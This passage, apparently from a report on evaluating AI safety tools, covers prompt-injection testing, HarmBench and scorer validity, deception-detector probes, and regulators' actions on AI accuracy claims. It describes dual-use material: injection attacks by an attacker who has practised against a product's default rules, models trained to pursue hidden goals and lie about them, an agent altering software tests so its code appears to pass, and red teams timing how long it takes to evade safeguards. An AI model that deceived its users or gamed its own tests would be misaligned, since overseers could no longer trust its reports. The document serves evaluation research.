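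The knowledge entry matters for Auto Mode because anyone can print its default rules with a command in Claude Code. Attackers can also install the product and practise on their own computers. The limits of three consecutive blocks and 20 in total restrict an agent within one session, but not this practice. A realistic threat model for Auto Mode therefore includes an attacker who knows the default rules and has practised many times before approaching a victim.

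A report also needs to define what it counts as an attempt, because "ten attempts" could mean ten runs of a finished attack or ten chances to revise one. Repeated runs show how consistently the tool responds to the same attack, while revisions show how well it withstands an attacker who learns from failure.

With these details, Anthropic could have described the result for one model like this:

Trajectory Labs tested Opus 5 in Auto Mode (Claude Code 2.1.205) with 72 indirect prompt injections optimised against Claude Opus 4.7. It ran each injection ten times, and none of the attempts succeeded. The attackers did not adapt to Opus 5 or Auto Mode, and the test did not cover other kinds of attack.

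## Whether safety scores measure what they name: HarmBench and deception detectors

Trajectory Labs could check whether an attack had leaked data. Many safety scores are meant to measure something that nobody can check so directly, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests or its intention to deceive. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly either.

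### What psychologists mean by construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to be reflected in their test performance. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. A publisher who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Higher scores among students whose friends rate them as more tense would support the anxiety interpretation, and a near-zero correlation between scores and career goals would count against ambition.

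Cronbach and Meehl call this web of expected relationships a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from the network, so if the network's predictions keep failing, researchers can no longer claim that their test measures the construct.

Later theorists disagreed about what validity is a property of. Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that it belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden treat it as a property of the test, which is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A filter can fail the second condition even when its scores agree with human judgments of harm, because it may be reacting to rudeness, which is common in harmful messages.

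The table gives an invented example of four kinds of evidence for a filter that a vendor sells as a detector of "harmful content".

| Evidence | What it supports | Example for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers everything the name promises | Specialists confirm that the test set includes every category in the harm policy, from fraud to self-harm |
| Convergent | The score agrees with a different measure of the same thing | Messages with high scores also get high harm ratings from reviewers who cannot see the scores |
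| Discriminant | The score does not follow something else | Harmless messages full of swear words get low scores |
| Predictive | The score forecasts an outcome | Accounts with high scores in March have more confirmed cases of abuse in April |

Fomin's injection probes, which relied partly on clues to the source dataset, would have failed a discriminant check.

### How the HarmBench audit worked

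In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, measures a single trait. HarmBench is a set of prompts that try to get a model to do something harmful. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages HarmBench results with those of four other benchmarks. Three of the four also appear to measure refusal of harmful requests, but their average pass rates are between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% for HarmBench, so those three barely separate the models.

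Stewart and colleagues call the possible trait "harmful refusal", a tendency to decline dangerous or forbidden requests. The term is theirs, so they tested a natural interpretation of HELM's score, not a claim its developers made in those words. They used 81 models' results on 398 prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 requests within a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks.

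If one trait drives the results, a single number for each model should be enough to predict which prompts it passes. Some prompts may simply be harder than others, so different pass rates for different types of prompt do not prove that there are several traits. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can separate the two explanations. In one common form, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

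P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with more of the trait from those with less. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing. In the three-trait version, each model has a separate θ for each type of prompt.

Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80% of the results, used it to predict the other 20%, and repeated this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss (lower is better). The last column shows the log-loss as the typical (geometric mean) probability that each version assigned to the actual result.

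| Traits assumed | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One, with every prompt equally informative | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| One, in the form that predicted best | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Three: direct, contextual and copyright | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven: topics of harm | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The three-trait version predicted better than the one-trait version in all five splits. The seven-trait version did slightly better, but it requires estimating many more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues prefer three traits. They conclude that one trait is too few but don't claim that the true number is three.

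They also report a log-loss of 0.470 for a single trait with the formula above, which makes the contrast look much larger, but that figure deserves little weight. The formula includes the "equally informative" version as a special case, so it should fit the training results at least as well. The published statistics imply that it fitted them much worse, with a log-loss of about 0.47 compared with 0.31, which suggests that the estimation went wrong. The main conclusion does not depend on that figure, because moving from one trait to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263 even when every prompt is equally informative.

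Copyright accounts for much of the separation. Models' levels on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while their levels on copyright correlate with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised the text, and much less on whether the model recognises a request as harmful.

Without the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted only slightly better than one (0.278 compared with 0.293). This comparison used the single-trait formula that had fitted the full set badly, so it is weaker evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different things.

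The second test looked for differential item functioning. If a prompt measures only harmful refusal, two models with the same level of that trait should be equally likely to pass it, regardless of who built them. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated trait level and compared the companies within each band. They simulated 5,000 sets of results with no difference between developers, and flagged a prompt only if its difference exceeded the largest difference in 95% of the simulations.

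Thirteen of the 398 prompts exceeded that limit. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright prompts, only one prompt exceeded it. This fits the idea that models with the same total score can be strong on different types of prompt. However, Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching models on their copyright results can also hide a real difference in how the two companies' models handle copyright. Models from one company also share training methods, so the 32 models are not independent examples. The prediction test is therefore the stronger evidence.

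### Which claims about HarmBench survive

A higher total score on HarmBench does not show that a model has a stronger general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Suppose model A passes all 100 copyright prompts and 179 of the other 298, while model B passes 20 copyright prompts and 259 of the others. Both pass 279 prompts, or 70%. But B passes 87% of the prompts that don't involve copyright and A passes only 60%, so someone worried about models helping with weapons or fraud should prefer B.

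The separate pass rates for direct, contextual and copyright requests remain valid, as does the total as a description of performance on this set of prompts. A total can also be useful without measuring one trait. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. But anyone who defends HarmBench's total this way must justify the weights. Copyright currently makes up a quarter of the score because HarmBench happens to contain 100 copyright prompts.

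The audit applies to HELM's version of HarmBench, which uses two judges and a strict rule for a pass. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the audit with HarmBench's original scoring method.

### How much the scorer changes the result

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five harm benchmarks into prompts and scorers. A scorer consists of a judge model, its instructions and the rule for calling an answer unsafe. For each of 13 open models, they used every scorer on the answers to every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that answer, so the scorers' disagreements could not come from differences in the answers.

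The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for in an unsafe answer | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | No refusal, with specific and convincing content | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A score of at least 4 out of 5 for complying against policy | About 29% |
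| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so a reader could easily assume that their percentages are comparable.

Across the study, changing the scorer affected unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 when only the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, not conclusive, and the design does not show whether the judge model, its instructions or the threshold matters most.

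At the extremes, rankings varied less than rates. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models under every ranked combination, while one finance-adapted model moved across nine positions. A buyer choosing between middle-ranked models could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two reputable benchmarks.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also looked for convergent and discriminant evidence in ten categories of harm. If privacy, for example, is a distinct and consistent category, different benchmarks should rank models similarly on it, and that agreement should be stronger than the agreement between privacy and other categories within one benchmark. Only four categories met this standard, including fraud, with correlations of 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 within them. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. Political campaigning and hate had similar gaps.

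With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, so the narrow pass for fraud is weak evidence. The large gaps are harder to dismiss. Judging from the prompts, they may arise because scorers define harm differently. When a model explains how data breaches expose private information, some scorers count the explanation as harmful, while others count only step-by-step instructions.

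### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what they are meant to measure. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because the models scored nearly the same or the answer format distorted the scores. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked models similarly. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with others in their group.

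Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. In a regression that distinguished three answer formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only whether a benchmark used a language model as judge, the coefficient for shared scoring was 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

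Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

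The evidence for other labels was stronger. Desai and colleagues could clearly distinguish refusal benchmarks from over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Guardrails have the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, and a single "safety" score that rewards only refusals would measure just one side of it.

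Weak agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is bad because, as Desai and colleagues point out, a concept such as bias may have several parts, and each benchmark can measure a different part well. A report can help by stating which part its benchmark is meant to measure, but many do not. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. About 68% used isolated single-turn exchanges, although many harms develop over a conversation. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

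The problem extends beyond safety. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025. Khan and Hadfield-Menell report that nearly all had weaknesses in how they defined a concept, turned it into a test or supported their claims. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) add in *EvalSafetyGap* that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why deception is hard to label

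People can read a model's answer and argue about whether it is harmful, but it is harder to see whether the model is trying to mislead them. Deception detectors are meant to warn people when it is. Many of these detectors are linear probes, like Fomin's injection detector, and read the model's internal activations. To measure their sensitivity, evaluators need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

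Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such cases for the most worrying kind of deception. They call it strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve an outcome. Whether an answer fits this definition depends on what the model believes and wants. Two annotators who disagree about an agent skill can settle the question by rereading its files, but a transcript may not contain enough information to show what the model believed and wanted.

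Error is the simplest poor proxy for strategic deception. A model that gives an outdated answer is wrong but isn't lying, so a detector that flags false answers may only be detecting errors.

A trained or instructed falsehood is closer to deception, but it may be only a reaction to a cue. Researchers have trained a model to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues compare this with an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators by instinct. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts to influence an opponent's beliefs, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to see through the bluff.

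In another test, the prompt said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user make a biological weapon, and it told the model to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. That explanation makes it unlikely that the model was trying to make the user believe the wrong answer. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse and follow the format instruction at the same time. They used an early version of this dataset, and its developers have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

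Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a benchmark has measured deception. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a US Secret Service agent guarding a breached facility, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and described its own posture and gaze as a novelist would. MASK's rules would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real, so it may not have been deceiving anyone, just as an actor who speaks false lines on stage is not deceiving the audience. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

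A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually still claimed to be Qwen after they told it to stop role-playing. When it had been playing the MASK characters, the same instruction almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If Gemini has in some sense accepted that it is Qwen, then "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, and a detector that doesn't flag it is correct. An evaluator who labelled the statement a lie would count that correct result as a miss.

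### Attempts to get better labels

One solution is to base the label on the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But an evaluator who relies on this will label all unwritten deception as honest, so the test cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive.

Another solution is to train a model to hold a particular belief or goal and then to lie about it. Evaluators still have to check that the training worked, which is harder if they have also trained the model to hide the belief.

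*Did you lie?* (2026) addresses these objections. It uses 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying to produce about 5,000 test samples. Because some role-play prompts may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, it uses these samples mainly to compare detectors. For stronger evidence, it relies on specially trained models whose beliefs the researchers could verify more thoroughly.

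*Telling FIBS* (2026) also uses specially trained models. One of them steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so when asked. A language model that was told about this hidden goal labelled the answers, and the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor of the trained model's reasoning had also flagged. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but limits that test to lies the monitor could detect.

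Labels can also fail to identify what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers training data in which the true answer is always the one that the instructions call for. A probe trained on these data could be detecting either truth or the required answer. The two differ only when the instructions call for a lie. In those cases, the probe's AUCs for detecting truth and for detecting the required answer must add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.3 on the first scores 0.7 on the second. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that probes often respond to concepts that merely accompany lying, and often fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

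A better test would vary the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends varying the model's incentives and the degree of oversight. If a model misleads people only when it would gain from their false belief, its behaviour is less likely to be a fixed reaction to a cue.

### Prediction without a settled construct

A developer might reply that none of this matters if the detector works. Cronbach and Meehl accept a version of that argument. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks doesn't care how well they handle blocks, only whether the score predicts something useful about their work. Smith and colleagues likewise say that a detector of specific, observable behaviour could be valuable even if the behaviour isn't strategic deception. For example, an agent might alter software tests so that its code appears to pass.

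*AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for "falsification" on records of Gemini agents at work. The probe has an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, it detects 56.8% of the records that contain falsification. At a threshold that flags 1%, it detects 18.9%. The false positive rate is per turn, while the detection rate is per record. If turns were independent, a record of 20 neutral turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold.

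The researchers fed the records to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations, not Gemini's. The probe can therefore only detect what GLM extracts from the record, and not an intention of Gemini's that the record doesn't reveal. This does not prevent the probe from predicting how a judge would label a record, but it rules out the claim that the probe reads Gemini's intentions.

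Cronbach and Meehl ask anyone who reports on a test's validity to state the proposed interpretation, how well the evidence supports it, and what that evidence is. A claim that the *AgentDecept* results can support might read:

> This probe predicts whether a judge will find falsification in the record of a Gemini agent's work. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, it detects 56.8% of the records in which the judge finds falsification. The result does not cover other kinds of agent or deception that the judge could not recognise.

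The last sentence excludes the case that worries Smith and colleagues most, a more capable model that has learned to hide its intentions. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for that case from existing records, so predicting one requires a theory of what the detector measures and evidence that the new model will contain the same thing. Until developers have both, they can use such a probe to decide which records people should read first, but not to conclude that a model is honest because the probe flagged nothing.

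## Accuracy claims before regulators: Workado and Pieces Technologies

A company that overstates what its tool can do may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The FTC acted against a "98 percent" accuracy claim for a detector of AI-written text. Texas challenged a claimed error rate of less than 1 in 100,000 for software that summarises hospital records. The maker used that error rate to assure hospitals that the software was safe, though the software isn't itself a safety tool.

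### Evidence before the claim

The FTC (1984) said in a policy statement that an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it, even if the advertisement only implies the claim. "98% accurate" is an objective claim because someone can check it. An advertiser who writes that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests.

The amount of evidence required depends on the product and the type of claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. These factors favour a fairly strict standard for a detector of AI-written text. A false alarm can lead a school to accuse an honest student of cheating, and a basic test costs little, because anyone can run the detector on chatbot output and on text written before chatbots existed.

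A company that advertises a claim before testing it breaks the rule even if the test proves the claim right. The FTC may still consider the later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, assesses the quality of the original evidence, or sets the scope of an order. The rule remains in force, according to *Advertising Claims Substantiation* (Lewis, 2026), a chapter of a law firm's guide for marketers.

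The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the Workado case defines "competent and reliable evidence" as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated it objectively, and their profession must generally accept that this kind of evidence gives accurate results. If professionals in the field would expect scientific evidence, only tests, analyses, research or studies qualify. The evidence must also be good enough, plentiful enough and recent enough when considered alongside all other relevant evidence, so a company can't rely on one good result and ignore a bad one.

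### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered its AI Content Detector to marketers, students and other writers, at one point for $49 a month. The FTC's *Complaint* compares its advertisements with the model behind the product:

| Advertisements | FTC's allegations |
|---|---|
| 98.3% accuracy | The figure came from tests on academic text |
| Training on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays and more | Training on research abstracts only |
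| Detection of text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard | Training on AI text from ChatGPT only |

Two students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis on machine-generated academic text and released it free of charge. Workado did not train or adjust the model, and ran no tests of its own. The students had tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and had put the results online. Workado used only the academic result, although most of its customers submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing.

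*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students' own page (Sivesind and Winje), gives the model's accuracy on research abstracts as 98.2%. The table draws on both that page and the complaint. The specificity calculations assume that half of each test set was AI-written and that both non-academic figures come from the same test.

| Text tested | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
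|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% | 53.2% | about 95.8% |

On these figures, the model raised about as many false alarms on non-academic text as on abstracts, but it missed nearly half of the AI-written text. Workado wrongly advertised a result for one kind of text as if it applied to every kind. The evidence would have supported the claim "98.2% accurate on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT". The mistake resembles the spectrum bias in the early studies of the CEA test.

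The FTC also made a mistake, reporting the detector's sensitivity as its accuracy. In its April 2025 press release, the FTC said that independent testing had found an "accuracy rate" of just 53% on general-purpose content, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The sensitivity was 53.2%, but the accuracy was 74.5%. The detector apparently flagged about 4% of human writing, whereas a coin toss would flag half. By the odds formula, a flag from the detector multiplied the odds that a text was AI-written by about 13, whereas a coin toss would leave those odds unchanged.

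The complaint compares the detector to a coin toss for a customer who submits only AI-written marketing copy to find out whether a detector would catch it. For that customer, accuracy is the same as sensitivity, because there is no human writing to classify. The press release left out this condition. The "independent" testers were independent of Workado, but they had developed the model themselves.

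The complaint's description of the product shows two further problems, although the FTC did not base its case on them. The students classified whole texts as human or AI-written, while Workado's product coloured each sentence red, orange or green. Accuracy on whole abstracts is weak evidence of accuracy on single sentences, and it doesn't cover a middle category. In one advertisement, Workado also claimed that the detector would flag human writing that sounded robotic. A tool that does this is partly measuring style, so it also has a construct validity problem.

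### What the order requires

The FTC approved the final order on 21 August 2025 by a vote of 3–0. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It doesn't have to pay a fine, but each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

The order covers any product that Workado sells for detecting AI-generated content, including images. Workado may make claims about such a product's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must have that evidence each time it makes a claim. This matters for detectors because a test on text from 2023 models may not support the same claim two years later.

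Workado must also keep the records behind its evidence, including:

- the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics
- the test data, their sources, and the proportion of cases in each class
- the processing of the test data, and how it differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps taken to avoid overlap between training and test data
- the reasons for considering the test data suitable for the product's expected uses
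- the statistical analyses, including tables of correct and incorrect classifications

The fifth item addresses the original fault most directly, because Workado would have struggled to explain why research abstracts were suitable for testing a detector of AI-written marketing copy.

Workado must also keep any evidence against a claim, including customer complaints, for five years after it last makes the claim. It had 180 days to tell its subscribers by email that the FTC says it lacked proof for the 98% claim. It must file a sworn compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. The order lasts at least 20 years.

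The FTC can require Workado to produce its test records within ten days, but outsiders have no right to see them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) supported the order but asked the FTC to require independent testing too. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made the same request and wanted Workado to publish its detectors' effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined both requests, replying that evidence for a claim can include independent testing and that the order's existing terms were adequate for the conduct in the complaint.

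### Pieces Technologies and "severe hallucinations"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. A language model "hallucinates" when it produces something false, such as a diagnosis the patient never had. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in a press release that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The release did not define "severe" or give the number of summaries checked.

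The 2023 Pieces Technologies release gave the hallucination rate as "<.001" without a percent sign, which means less than 1 in 1,000. By September 2024, the advertised rate was a hundred times lower. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, the company had claimed a severe hallucination rate of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", which are the same number. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* instead applies the first figure to "critical" hallucinations and the second to "severe" ones. If that is right, the company gave the same limit for two categories of error. Without definitions and counts, hospitals could not tell whether the software had improved a hundredfold in a year.

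The Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found deceptive accuracy claims by Pieces. Elsewhere, the attorney general's office said more cautiously that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The FTC could cite published test results in the Workado case, but Texas did not publish a measured error rate to compare with the one Pieces claimed.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also said that the industry lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk, and that Pieces was developing one. Without a common scale, it is more important for a company to publish its own. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) has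 since proposed one way to classify such errors.

The agreement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, carries no financial penalty. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. Pieces can skip these disclosures if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the type of data and models used in training, the product's intended purpose, its known limitations, and misuses that could make errors or harm more likely.

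The auditor option could leave readers with less information. An auditor might confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000 under the company's own definition of "severe", but a hospital that had never seen the definition wouldn't know which errors the rate excluded.

### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose the rate is per summary and reviewers find no severe errors. The zero-failure formula, solved for the number of trials, gives

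n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,572

Reviewers would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries to put the 95% upper bound at 1 in 100,000. If they found any severe errors, they would need more:

| Severe errors found | Summaries to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |

Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one reviewer. If reviewers noticed only 80% of severe errors, they would have to check about 375,000 summaries. An automated checker would be faster, but someone would first have to measure how many severe errors it misses.

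The million summaries in the 2023 release do not count as a million checks. Doctors using a summary may miss an error, or correct it without reporting it. The summaries were also not independent. They covered about 72,000 patients, with roughly 14 summaries each, and a false diagnosis could reappear in every later summary for the same patient. If each patient counts as one independent case, even a perfect result would only show that fewer than about 1 in 24,000 patients had a severe error.

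Published safety reviews are much smaller. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a hospital study in which doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries. They judged one likely to cause moderate harm and none likely to cause severe harm. This result is encouraging, but the upper bound on the rate of severe harm is 3%, 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

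The number of errors a rate implies also depends on whether it is measured per summary or per sentence. By September 2024, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contained a severe error, fewer than 54 of 5.4 million would contain one. If the rate applied to sentences and each summary had 20, there could be more than 1,000 severe errors.

### Legal duties and scientific reporting

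Neither settlement requires everything that a scientific report should contain:

| Information | Workado | Pieces | Scientific report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric's definition and calculation | Keep on file | Disclose in advertising, unless an auditor supports the claim | Publish |
| Test data and their sources | Keep on file | Not listed | Publish |
| Counts of correct and incorrect results | Keep on file | Not listed | Publish |
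| Evidence against the claim | Keep on file | Not listed | Publish |
| Known limitations | Not listed | Disclose to customers | Publish |

The Workado order requires more detail about testing, but the public doesn't see it. The Pieces agreement gives customers more information, including how the company calculated a rate, but the company doesn't have to tell them how many summaries it checked. For now, whether companies publish the remaining details depends mostly on voluntary templates.

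Neither settlement prescribes a test method or a test set. This is understandable in the Workado order, because a set of AI-written texts chosen in 2025 would be useless long before the order expires. The order relies on methods that the profession generally accepts, so its strictness depends on how far professionals agree. Experts can readily agree that a test on research abstracts doesn't support a claim about marketing copy, but may find it harder to settle how many texts, writers and language models a good test needs.

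Neither settlement includes a threat model. This matters less for Pieces, whose main risk is its software's own mistakes, but it matters a great deal for Workado's detector of AI-written text, because some writers will try to avoid detection. Workado sold them a way to do this, and one of its 2024 advertisements both claimed 98% accuracy and offered to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". A buyer needs to know whether a detection rate covers text rewritten to avoid detection, but the order doesn't specifically require Workado to test its detector on such text or to tell buyers if it hasn't.

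## Reporting templates from government and independent evaluators

Neither settlement makes a company publish its test data or its counts, so buyers depend on what companies choose to disclose. Government institutes, independent researchers and an industry group have written templates for that disclosure. Most templates concern AI models that might help someone cause mass harm, so a vendor has to adapt them for a guardrail or a scanner.

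### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A companion template turns the steps into a list of questions for developers. The table paraphrases the steps as questions, with invented answers for a chatbot.

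| Step | What the developer has to answer | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | What must the safeguards prevent, by whom, and on what assumptions? | People who cannot program must not get working malware |
| 2. Make a safeguards plan | Which safeguards will the deployed system have? | Filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, weekly updates |
| 3. Document the evidence | How well do they work, and which outsiders gathered or checked the evidence? | An outside team attacked the system for 400 hours, and its log is attached |
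| 4. Plan regular reassessment | How will the developer find out if the safeguards get weaker? | A new test every three months |
| 5. Decide whether this is enough | Why do the evidence and the plan together meet the requirements? | A written argument, which a university group has reviewed |

The institute suggests deriving the requirements from the company's existing rules. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyber attacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyber attacks". The new rule applies to the system rather than its users, so a tester can show that the system fails it.

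The plan in step 2 covers filters and similar measures inside the system, measures that keep attackers from getting access, and maintenance to keep both effective. For step 3, the institute accepts evidence such as static tests, automated attacks and red teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards.

A developer who writes down the requirements before testing cannot easily pick a convenient one after seeing the results. For the same reason, STARD has authors report whether they set their threshold in advance. Step 4 gives a test result something like an expiry date, which vendors' figures usually lack. But the institute's summary of the steps does not cover false alarms, so a chatbot that refused every request could meet the requirement in the table.

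### From attackers' effort to an estimate of risk

Step 5 is the hardest because a red team's results alone don't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, with evidence for each part. In the paper, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

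The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).
3. The developer plots the requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent on evading the safeguards.
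4. Testers keep their accounts even when the system would have banned them, but the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate red team finds out how long it takes to get around the identity checks.
5. The developer combines the testers' curves into one and extrapolates it.

The next stage converts time into risk. For any situation, the expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

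Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds after time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer wants to know the uplift, which is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

Safeguards enter the formula by stretching time. Suppose a novice makes r requests, could make Q of them a day without safeguards, and has to spend E(r) days evading the safeguards to get them all answered. Then

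p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some novices will have given up by then.

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Sixty percent of the attackers stop after 30 days, 30% after 60 and 10% after 120. The chance of success grows in proportion to the time spent. After 30 days it is 1% with an unprotected assistant and 0.1% with no assistant.

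| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.16% | $1.6 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1.6% | $16 million | $14.4 million |
| Each day's work costs one extra day of evasion | 0.8% | $8 million | $6.4 million |
| Each day's work costs three extra days | 0.4% | $4 million | $2.4 million |

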